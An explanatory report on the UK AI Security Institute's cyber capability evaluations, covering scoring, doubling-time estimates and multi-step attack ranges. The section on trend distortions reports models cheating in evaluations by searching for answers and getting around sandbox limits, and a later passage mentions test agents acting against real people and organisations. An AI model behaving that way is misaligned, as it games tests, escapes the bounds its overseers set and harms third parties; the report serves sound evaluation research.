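# The UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations as early warning of risk

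## What does the AI Security Institute test, and what did its first joint reports find?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government's science and technology ministry. It tests advanced AI models, often before their release, to find out how much they could help someone cause serious harm. Hacking has been one of its main subjects from the start. The Institute is called "UK AISI" when discussed alongside its American counterpart in 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

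Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, launched the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". It took its current name on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, added that the Institute's work "won't change". That seems right for the hacking tests, since the Institute had listed cyber offence among its priorities a year earlier.

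AISI relies on companies to let it see unreleased models. It is not a regulator, and the companies decide whether to release a model. *Our First Year* (November 2024), by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported that 16 models were tested in the first year and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies taking part. Ilott and Leung also wrote that AISI could not publish everything it found, because the results often contain sensitive material.

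A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome people want warning of, as building permit applications rise before construction does. A hacking score might be a leading indicator of real cyber harm, because a model has to be able to break into a computer before criminals can use it to do so, and because AISI can test a model before the public has it. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) calls this "an early warning system for concerning risks". UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) goes further, stating that "Evaluations should strive to be predictive", meaning that even a test too hard for today's models should show how close they are to passing it.

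### How AISI makes a score

AISI's automated hacking tests of 2024 were capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format from competitions between human hackers. The task-setter hides a string of characters, the flag, in a target computer system, and the player has to break in or decode something to get it. In one of AISI's easier tasks, the player has to decipher a small program deliberately written to be hard to read. In a harder one, the player has to poison a DNS cache, which means corrupting the stored records that computers use to find websites, so that visitors to one site land on another. CTFs are easy to mark automatically because a program only has to check whether the model has produced the right string.

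A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers put it inside an agent scaffold, software that lets it run commands and use tools over many steps. US AISI and UK AISI described theirs in November 2024, in the technical report on their first published joint test. It works as a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, the available tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
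2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by a proposed action.
3. The scaffold turns the reply into a command, runs it in a sandbox (a virtual computer walled off from other systems), adds the output to the record and starts again.

The loop ends when the model finds the flag or runs out of steps. The model has much the same tools a human would use: a command line, Python, Kali Linux's security programs, and Ghidra, which turns compiled software back into readable code. AISI gave little help in the prompt, often just the target's address and a request to find the flag. In 2024 the agents sometimes tried to reach websites that were blocked, but by 2026 UK AISI was deliberately allowing internet access in its cyber tests.

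Because models answer with some randomness, the testers ran each task ten times and counted success in two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts, and it can be far higher. If each attempt at a task has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The two institutes defended Pass@10 by arguing that a user can often check easily whether a hack has worked, and so can keep trying until one does. That argument is fair for a puzzle, but on a live network the failed attempts might set off alarms, so Pass@10 is best read as a measure of what a model can do when failure has no consequences.

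Each task also has a difficulty level, based on the human skill it should take to solve. A *technical non-expert* knows little or nothing about cybersecurity but has some technical background, such as a software engineer's. An *apprentice* has one to three years of professional experience, a *practitioner* has three to ten, and an *expert* is a veteran with deep knowledge. Two higher levels represent moderately resourced and well-resourced nation states. A task can have several ratings. For example, AISI rated DNS cache poisoning at apprentice level for network skills but at technical non-expert level for exploiting a weakness.

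Everything AISI has published since relies heavily on these difficulty levels, which in 2024 were based mostly on judgement. The people who wrote or adapted a task proposed its level, and an in-house researcher then adjusted the ratings for consistency. Results from human competitors informed the ratings of only 15 of the 47 tasks. As late as May 2025, UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* still listed checking the levels against human performance as future work. AISI also gave no guarantee that an "apprentice-level" task resembles anything an apprentice does at work, so the share of these tasks a model solves does not measure how much of an apprentice's job it can do.

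The flags also did not meet AISI's own aim of making tests predictive. The October 2024 post recommended partial credit for incomplete solutions, or milestones along the way, so that tests would show progress before a model could solve the whole task. With a flag, a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that never starts, so gradual progress shows up only through the mix of easier and harder tasks.

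### Inspect and the case for shared tests

AISI runs its tests on Inspect, software it built and released as open source in spring 2024. Inspect sets up repeatable multi-step tests, connects them to a model, scores the results and keeps a detailed log. By June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection offered more than 200 ready-made evaluations. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had built their own work on Inspect, as had other governments.

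Hacking tests need more than a list of questions, because somebody has to build the computers that the model will attack. Teams used to rewrite that setup code for each new benchmark. AISI released an extension in 2025 to spare them the trouble, and explained it in UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. A test's author writes two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the machines it runs on. From these the author can produce variants, with a different prompt or different tools, and can verify that the task has a solution at all. (An unsolvable task drags down every model's score and looks exactly like a hard one.)

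Cybench, a shared benchmark developed by researchers at Stanford University, consists of 40 CTFs from four professional-level competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. Each comes with the time the first human team took to solve it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* packages the tasks so that anyone with access to a model can run them with a single command. US AISI used Cybench for its half of both joint tests, with agents built on Inspect, and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. Sharing tasks and settings lets two teams find out whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better setup.

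Solutions to public tasks may appear in a model's training data, so AISI keeps most of its own tasks private. This protects the scores but means outsiders cannot check them, and neither institute had a way to avoid this problem.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, the two institutes tested it for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings. They published the findings on 19 November. The scores are now out of date, since UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average. But the 2024 reports remain the most detailed public account of how the Institute arrives at its numbers.

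AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet on 47 tasks. Specialists inside and outside AISI had written 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from a public competition. On the 29 non-expert tasks, the upgraded Sonnet reached a Pass@10 of 90%, compared with 82% for the older Sonnet and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks, it reached 36%, compared with 29% for the older Sonnet and zero for GPT-4o. Every model failed three tasks at practitioner level or above. In some skills, scores fell steeply above the non-expert level. In network operations, the upgraded Sonnet solved 72% of the 18 non-expert tasks and none of the four harder ones. In planning and carrying out attacks, it failed all eight tasks at apprentice level or above.

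AISI also looked for signs that the model's training data had included the public tasks. The model scored slightly lower on the private tasks, as would be expected if it had trained on the public ones, but the two sets of tasks differed in other ways and were too small to establish the cause.

In the most informative part of the exercise, which was qualitative, AISI's staff returned to three tasks to see how much human help the model would need to finish them. Sometimes they added hints to the prompt, and sometimes they supervised the attempt, approving or editing each of the model's steps and redirecting it when it strayed. On My Place, a practitioner-to-expert task, the model reliably identified two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic one, even with hints. On Cookie Injection, an apprentice task, it sometimes suggested the right weakness but failed to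 write a working attack even after the testers gave it the strategy and an outline of the code. On DNS cache poisoning, it found every device on the network and drew up a correct plan but could not carry it out.

In all three cases the model understood more than it could carry out. A flag-based score records each case as a zero, the same score a model that understood nothing would get, though the difference matters to someone worried about the next model. AISI's research agenda later made the related point that automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, and so do not show what a skilled attacker would get out of it.

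US AISI's result was in the opposite direction from AISI's. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet had a Pass@10 of 32.5%, slightly below the best reference model's 35%. The difference is one task out of 40, well within the margin of error. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

A month later US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. This time the new model scored higher on Cybench, with a Pass@10 of 45% against 35% for the best reference models. The standard errors, which estimate how much a score would move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks, were 8.0 and 7.6 points. o1 solved every task that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts and another in only one. The gain looks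 more like a strength in cryptography than a general advance in hacking.

o1 showed no sign of an advance on AISI's tasks. It scored 79% on non-expert-level tasks, while the upgraded Sonnet scored 90% and also solved a practitioner-level task that o1 did not. o1 solved no vulnerability task that all the other models had failed.

| Pass@10 | Upgraded Sonnet, November | Upgraded Sonnet, December | o1, December |
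|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, non-expert tasks | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| AISI, apprentice tasks | 36% of 14 | 46% of 13 | 36% or 46% of 13 |
| US AISI, Cybench (40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |

The December report's summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, the same as Sonnet's, but the body of the report gives it as 36%. The official web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%. However, a score of 36% is impossible with 13 tasks, because solving five gives 38% and solving six gives 46%. At least one of the published figures is wrong, and it is unclear from them whether o1 matched Sonnet at this level or trailed it.

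Sonnet's own score also rose, from 36% in November to 46% in December, although only the test had changed. It solved five of 14 tasks in November and six of 13 in December, so the ten-point rise came from one more solved task and one fewer task in the set. Sonnet's November lead over its predecessor, 36% to 29%, was also a difference of one task, five against four. By the formula the institutes used in November, the standard error on five out of 14 is about 13 points. Any trend based on a few models and so few tasks could be due to chance.

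The error bars also don't account for the scaffold, as the institutes acknowledged. The early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from mistakes. AISI had fixed a faulty Python tool and a missing hostname after its first full run with Sonnet, and performance rose. Each Cybench attempt stopped at 100 messages, a limit that affected models differently. Halving it lowered Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point in November, whereas o1 kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and warned that their results might understate what the models could do with more time and more attempts. The scores therefore measure a model together with its tools and budget, and in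 most respects they are a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What the institutes declined to claim

Both reports open with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or fit for release. The results are preliminary and cover a narrow set of abilities, and the comparisons between models are included to help interpretation but cannot reliably rank them. AISI had also cautioned in its October post that "strong claims should not be drawn directly from automated testing in isolation".

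AISI did not assess three of the nine skill areas it had identified as important for a cyber-attack: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. Social engineering is a common way into real organisations. Most tasks were at the two lowest difficulty levels. Only two tasks were at expert level, and none were at the nation-state levels, which AISI thought were inherently hard to test automatically because of the resources such attackers have. Tests came later that used simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

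In both reports, US AISI also acknowledged that it had not linked test scores to harm. It wrote that observing how people misuse released models, and how defenders use them, would give better evidence of what the results mean in the real world, but neither report contains such observations.

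## How fast are the scores rising, and how firm is the estimate?

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, enough to plot a trend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 without naming them. The report says the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and that in 2025 AISI tested the first model able to complete any expert-level task. It also says that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need, grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", which means progress could be faster.

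The expert-level claim is weaker than it sounds, because one model succeeding once on one task is enough to make it true. The apprentice figure is more reliable because it averages ten attempts at each task. But the line on AISI's chart shows the best model to date, so it cannot fall even when a newer model does worse.

AISI wrote that the report "should not be read as a forecast", that success in a controlled test may not carry over to real use, and that readers should not make much of small differences between data points. It also suspected that its scores were too low, because it often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further for a particular purpose), does not use as much computing power on each attempt as it could, and does not always build a custom scaffold. The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest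 picture yet*, repeats that the findings are not a prediction and adds that they are not an assessment of real-world risk.

Both documents contain errors about the difficulty levels. The Trends Report's list of milestones defines apprentice level as less than one year of experience, which makes the models' starting point look lower than it was. Its glossary gives one to three years, the definition AISI used in 2024. The report defines expert level as more than ten years of experience, but the press release gives "up to 10 years", which makes the models' best result look less impressive. Neither error affects the data, but anyone relying on the summaries would get the levels wrong.

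### How AISI calculates a doubling time

AISI borrowed its method from METR, which developed it for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, explains the cyber version. Every task in the narrow cyber suite, AISI's collection of separate hacking tasks, has a length, which is the time a human expert would take to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs a model on the whole suite and fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that starts near 100% for short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones. One way to write it is:

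P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If b is 1, the odds of success halve when a task doubles in length. The odds are one to one at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With b at 1, its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes, so the estimate need not conflict with the Trends Report's figure of "over an hour", which is a 50% horizon.

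AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date, which assumes that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is D months, a horizon of H becomes H × 2^(m/D) after m months. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of eight months gives 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after a year. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. After two years, the horizons are just over two hours and more than nine hours. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and not a prediction, so these figures show how far apart the two estimates are but are a poor guide to where models will be in two years.

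### From eight months to 4.7

AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. The estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. The real uncertainty is wider than this range, which does not allow for errors in the task lengths or for the effects of the test setup.

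The estimate can be compared with two outside figures. AISI calculated one from METR's published horizons for software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, produced the other by applying METR's method to hacking with the help of ten professional security experts, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Tasks | Counting from | Doubling time |
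|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | Late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 2024 | 5.7 months |

Lyptus's two figures come from the same study but use different starting dates. AISI's estimate probably fell partly because its newer trend line also starts later, leaving out 2023 and most of 2024, when progress was slower. This evidence suggests that hacking ability began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, but AISI's two figures don't show that the pace nearly doubled between November and February.

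The recent figures, from 4.2 to 5.7 months, agree fairly well even though the teams used different tasks. But they are all based on METR's method, so any fault in it would affect all of them.

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the February trend. AISI wrote in May that it could not yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time in that data only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0.

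By then the narrow suite had 95 tasks, including a newer advanced set. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks in that set of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The smallest number of attempts that produces all four percentages is 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview, too small a difference to rank the two, and both succeeded on at least 17 more than either of the other models.

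Those scores are not directly comparable with the expert-level milestone of 2025, because the tasks had changed. AISI keeps a fixed subset of 70 tasks for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* classifies 18 of them as technical non-expert, 25 as apprentice, 19 as practitioner and only eight as expert. On this subset, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), performed about as well in June 2026 as the best closed models released four months earlier. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that four-month gap is a little less than one doubling.

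### What could make the trend look too steep

A flag shows that a model obtained the right string, but not how. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It defined cheating as any shortcut to the goal that broke the rules or went outside the task, such as searching the web for the answer or getting around the sandbox's limits. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each, which matches five attempts at each of 95 tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

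If testers count a flag that a model got by cheating, the score overstates its hacking ability. Based on these rates, GPT-5.4's overall score is at most about 14 points too high, which assumes that every cheating run ended with a flag and that none of those runs would have succeeded honestly. The true error is probably much smaller, since some attempts to cheat fail and some of the models could have solved the task without cheating.

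Cheating affects the doubling time only if it has become more common or more successful over time. There is no such pattern among the three OpenAI models, and the oldest has the highest cheating rate. However, models from 2023 and 2024 may have been too weak to cheat successfully, in which case some of the rise in scores since then would come from better cheating. Cheating could distort the results most on the long tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and a shortcut on one would affect a sixth of the evidence at that length.

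The task lengths are another weak point, because most of them are experts' guesses. If the guesses were too long by the same proportion on every task, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would not change. These errors distort the doubling time only if they grow or shrink with task length. Suppose the best models progress from 15-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks, which is five doublings. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, the models have managed only four doublings, and a doubling time of 4.7 months should have been about 5.9. If experts underestimate the long tasks instead, progress has been faster than estimated. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so the error could go either way.

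The estimate also depends on the choice of those six tasks. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that models find harder or easier than the current ones.

### What the token cap hides

AISI has measured how its cap on tokens affects the trend, and the cap makes progress look slower than it is. When AISI estimates horizons, it stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write. Using the same cap for every model keeps their results comparable, but it lowers the results of newer models more than those of older ones.

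The first evidence came from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the AI security company Irregular. AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens on a subset of its private tasks and condensed the earlier part of each attempt so that the model could keep going. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more than older ones. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which would deter few criminals. AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

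*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used results from ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, each with five attempts at 71 of AISI's hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not show the most they could do. Newer models solved more of the hard tasks, solved them more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could do. The paper recommends comparing generations of models at matched token budgets, across a wide range of budgets. AISI's horizon estimates match budgets across models, but only at a single low budget.

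AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that best separate the newest models from their predecessors. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier from about two hours to about 14 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same sevenfold rise would take about 13 months of progress.

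For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If that were true for the whole period since late 2024, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.9. The lower figure is only an illustration, because AISI's comparison covers just the most recent year, but 4.7 months is more likely to be too long than too short.

The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the direction of the change. In May the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends beyond anything AISI had tested. AISI had also written that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The later work used a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from becoming extreme when the data don't determine its shape, so the result depends partly on the penalty.

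Even the two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding in May that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the same cap. One possible explanation is that the model failed some shorter tasks. AISI warns that models struggle with some things that people do quickly, and found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model, and a single time horizon hides a lot of variation between tasks.

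### Scaffolds and the top of the scale

A better scaffold also raises scores. In an experiment for the Trends Report, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure of the agent around one leading model. The model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent also needed only about 13% of the tokens that a basic scaffold used to reach 25% success. (The report is unclear about whether the ten-point gain was on the tasks AISI had used for tuning. If it was, the gain on unfamiliar tasks might be smaller.)

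AISI's simple scaffold therefore makes its horizons too short, and it may also make the trend too steep. On a public software benchmark, AISI found that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds was largest in late 2024, at almost 40%, and had since shown signs of shrinking. If the same is true of hacking, a simple scaffold holds back older models more than the newest ones, and the measured trend is steeper than the progress of the best available agents. A smaller bias flattens the trend instead. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date, which makes early models look better than they were.

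The newest models are also close to the top of the scale. With a 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The suite has no tasks long enough to show where such models begin to fail, so the upper error bars on the latest horizons are very large. It could not distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 50, and it would barely register any further progress.

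This may be why AISI has not replaced the 4.7-month figure. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes none announcing a new doubling time, although the mid-2026 work on token budgets qualifies the old one. AISI's most recent cyber result, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), comes from a simulated network rather than the narrow suite. AISI cites it as evidence of a rapid advance since April.

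## Can the models carry out a whole attack on a network?

In the narrow suite, a model finishes a task once it has the flag, but an attacker who wants a company's research files has to find the machines, get into one, steal login details, work out what else those details open, and keep going until they reach the files. Nobody tells them which weakness matters, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

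The chance of failure also builds up from step to step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each one and cannot retry. With a 90% chance per step, it would finish about 3% of its attacks (0.9³²). With a 99% chance, it would finish about 72%. A model can therefore do very well on separate tasks but almost never complete an attack, until a small gain in reliability lets it complete most of them. In real attempts a model has better odds than this, because it can notice that something has failed and try another way, but short tasks do little to test that skill.

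AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. When the testers know the route, they can count the steps a model completes or place flags along the way, so an unfinished attack, unlike an unfinished CTF, still earns a partial score. Long attacks also use a lot of text. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, 40 times the cap it used when estimating time horizons, and thought that models would probably do even better with more.

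### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI listed cyber ranges among its methods in the Trends Report of December 2025, but the headline hacking results in that report came from separate tasks. In March 2026 AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of network that runs machinery. AISI credits the American security company SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges, in a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

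No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, when AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

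Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5's figure also changed from the two successes in ten that gentic.news had reported earlier. But the change from no completed attacks to several is real, whatever the exact rates. By the simple formula above, a model needs a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three attacks in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten.

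AISI concluded from the newer version of Mythos Preview that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. This is a problem for early warning because AISI often tests a model before its developer has finished work on it, so the version that reaches the public may be better at hacking than the one AISI measured.

Both ranges were easy in important ways. They simulated small networks with no active defences, the attack began after someone had already gained access, and AISI had left a weak route for the models to find. AISI wrote in May that its evidence did not show how these abilities "will translate against defended, real-world systems".

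### Zero Energy

AISI followed these two with harder ranges, on which it consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in a blog post and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy tests whether a model can find its own way through a network that experts have reviewed for security and that contains no planted route.

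Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. The corporate, management and research systems each have separate accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the computers. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login details. It has to take administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section and prove it by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

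AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Range | Where the attack starts | Planted route | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | Yes | Mythos Preview (newer version) 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | Yes | Mythos Preview (newer version) 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Outside by design, but with unintended access to internal systems | No | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

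An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. That is still far above the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The gap between the models looks much smaller on separate tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on short challenges of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On Zero Energy, the same two models were at opposite ends of the scale. The tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but this is the pattern to expect if small gains in reliability add up over a long attack. A range can therefore give little warning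 by itself, because a test on which one model never succeeds and another always does shows that something has changed, but not how close the weaker model was to succeeding.

AISI was most struck by how the models got in. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in any of its earlier ranges. This judgement is qualitative. The difference may also be partly due to how the ranges were designed, because a model has less need to do research when there is a planted weakness to find.

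Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429, so the newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Either cost would deter few criminals who had access to the model.

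AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing the five months it took to build the test with the five hours it took to pass it does not show how long human attackers would need. AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The results therefore show a large advance since April, but not its size on a common scale like the one time horizons try to provide for separate tasks.

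Testing conditions had also changed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in a July 2026 test acted against real people and organisations, which its *Incident Report* disclosed that August. Around 1 October, it resumed most of its testing under tighter internet controls, which AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Differences between earlier and later scores may therefore partly reflect what the agents could look up. Zero Energy had no internet access, so the Astra models could not search the web for an answer. If this affected the difficulty of their task, it made it harder.

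### How much of a real attack did Zero Energy test?

The largest gap in the test is that Zero Energy ran automated security software but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut the attacker out. AISI says the results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. A median run lasted more than 15 hours, which is a long time for an attacker to go without anyone stepping in. Irregular's figures suggest that models have improved much less at stealth than at the other skills. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%.

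The models also had an unplanned head start. A mistake in the setup of the range's router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI accepts that they effectively began with a foothold in the network. Real networks contain mistakes like this, so a model that exploits one is showing a useful skill. But the intended outer defences went largely untested, and Zero Energy was more like the earlier ranges than AISI had meant it to be. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

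The network also lacked some protections. AISI had turned off a group of Windows features that help protect stored login secrets from attackers, because they did not work well with the software simulating the network. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they could have had flaws that an up-to-date company would have fixed. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. This could make it harder to attack, because there are fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search through.

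UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so a member of the public who asked the released GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would not get the same help. OpenAI tightened those safeguards at launch and vets people who want broader access. These measures limit the immediate risk more than the long-term one. UK AISI wrote in the Trends Report that it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Safeguards also offer little protection once a model of similar ability is available to download.

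The result could also understate what the models can do. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve it, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability in this environment, where they succeeded every time and so never reached their limits. It is less obviously right for attacks on real companies, which may have defenders that the test lacked and who could lower the success rate.

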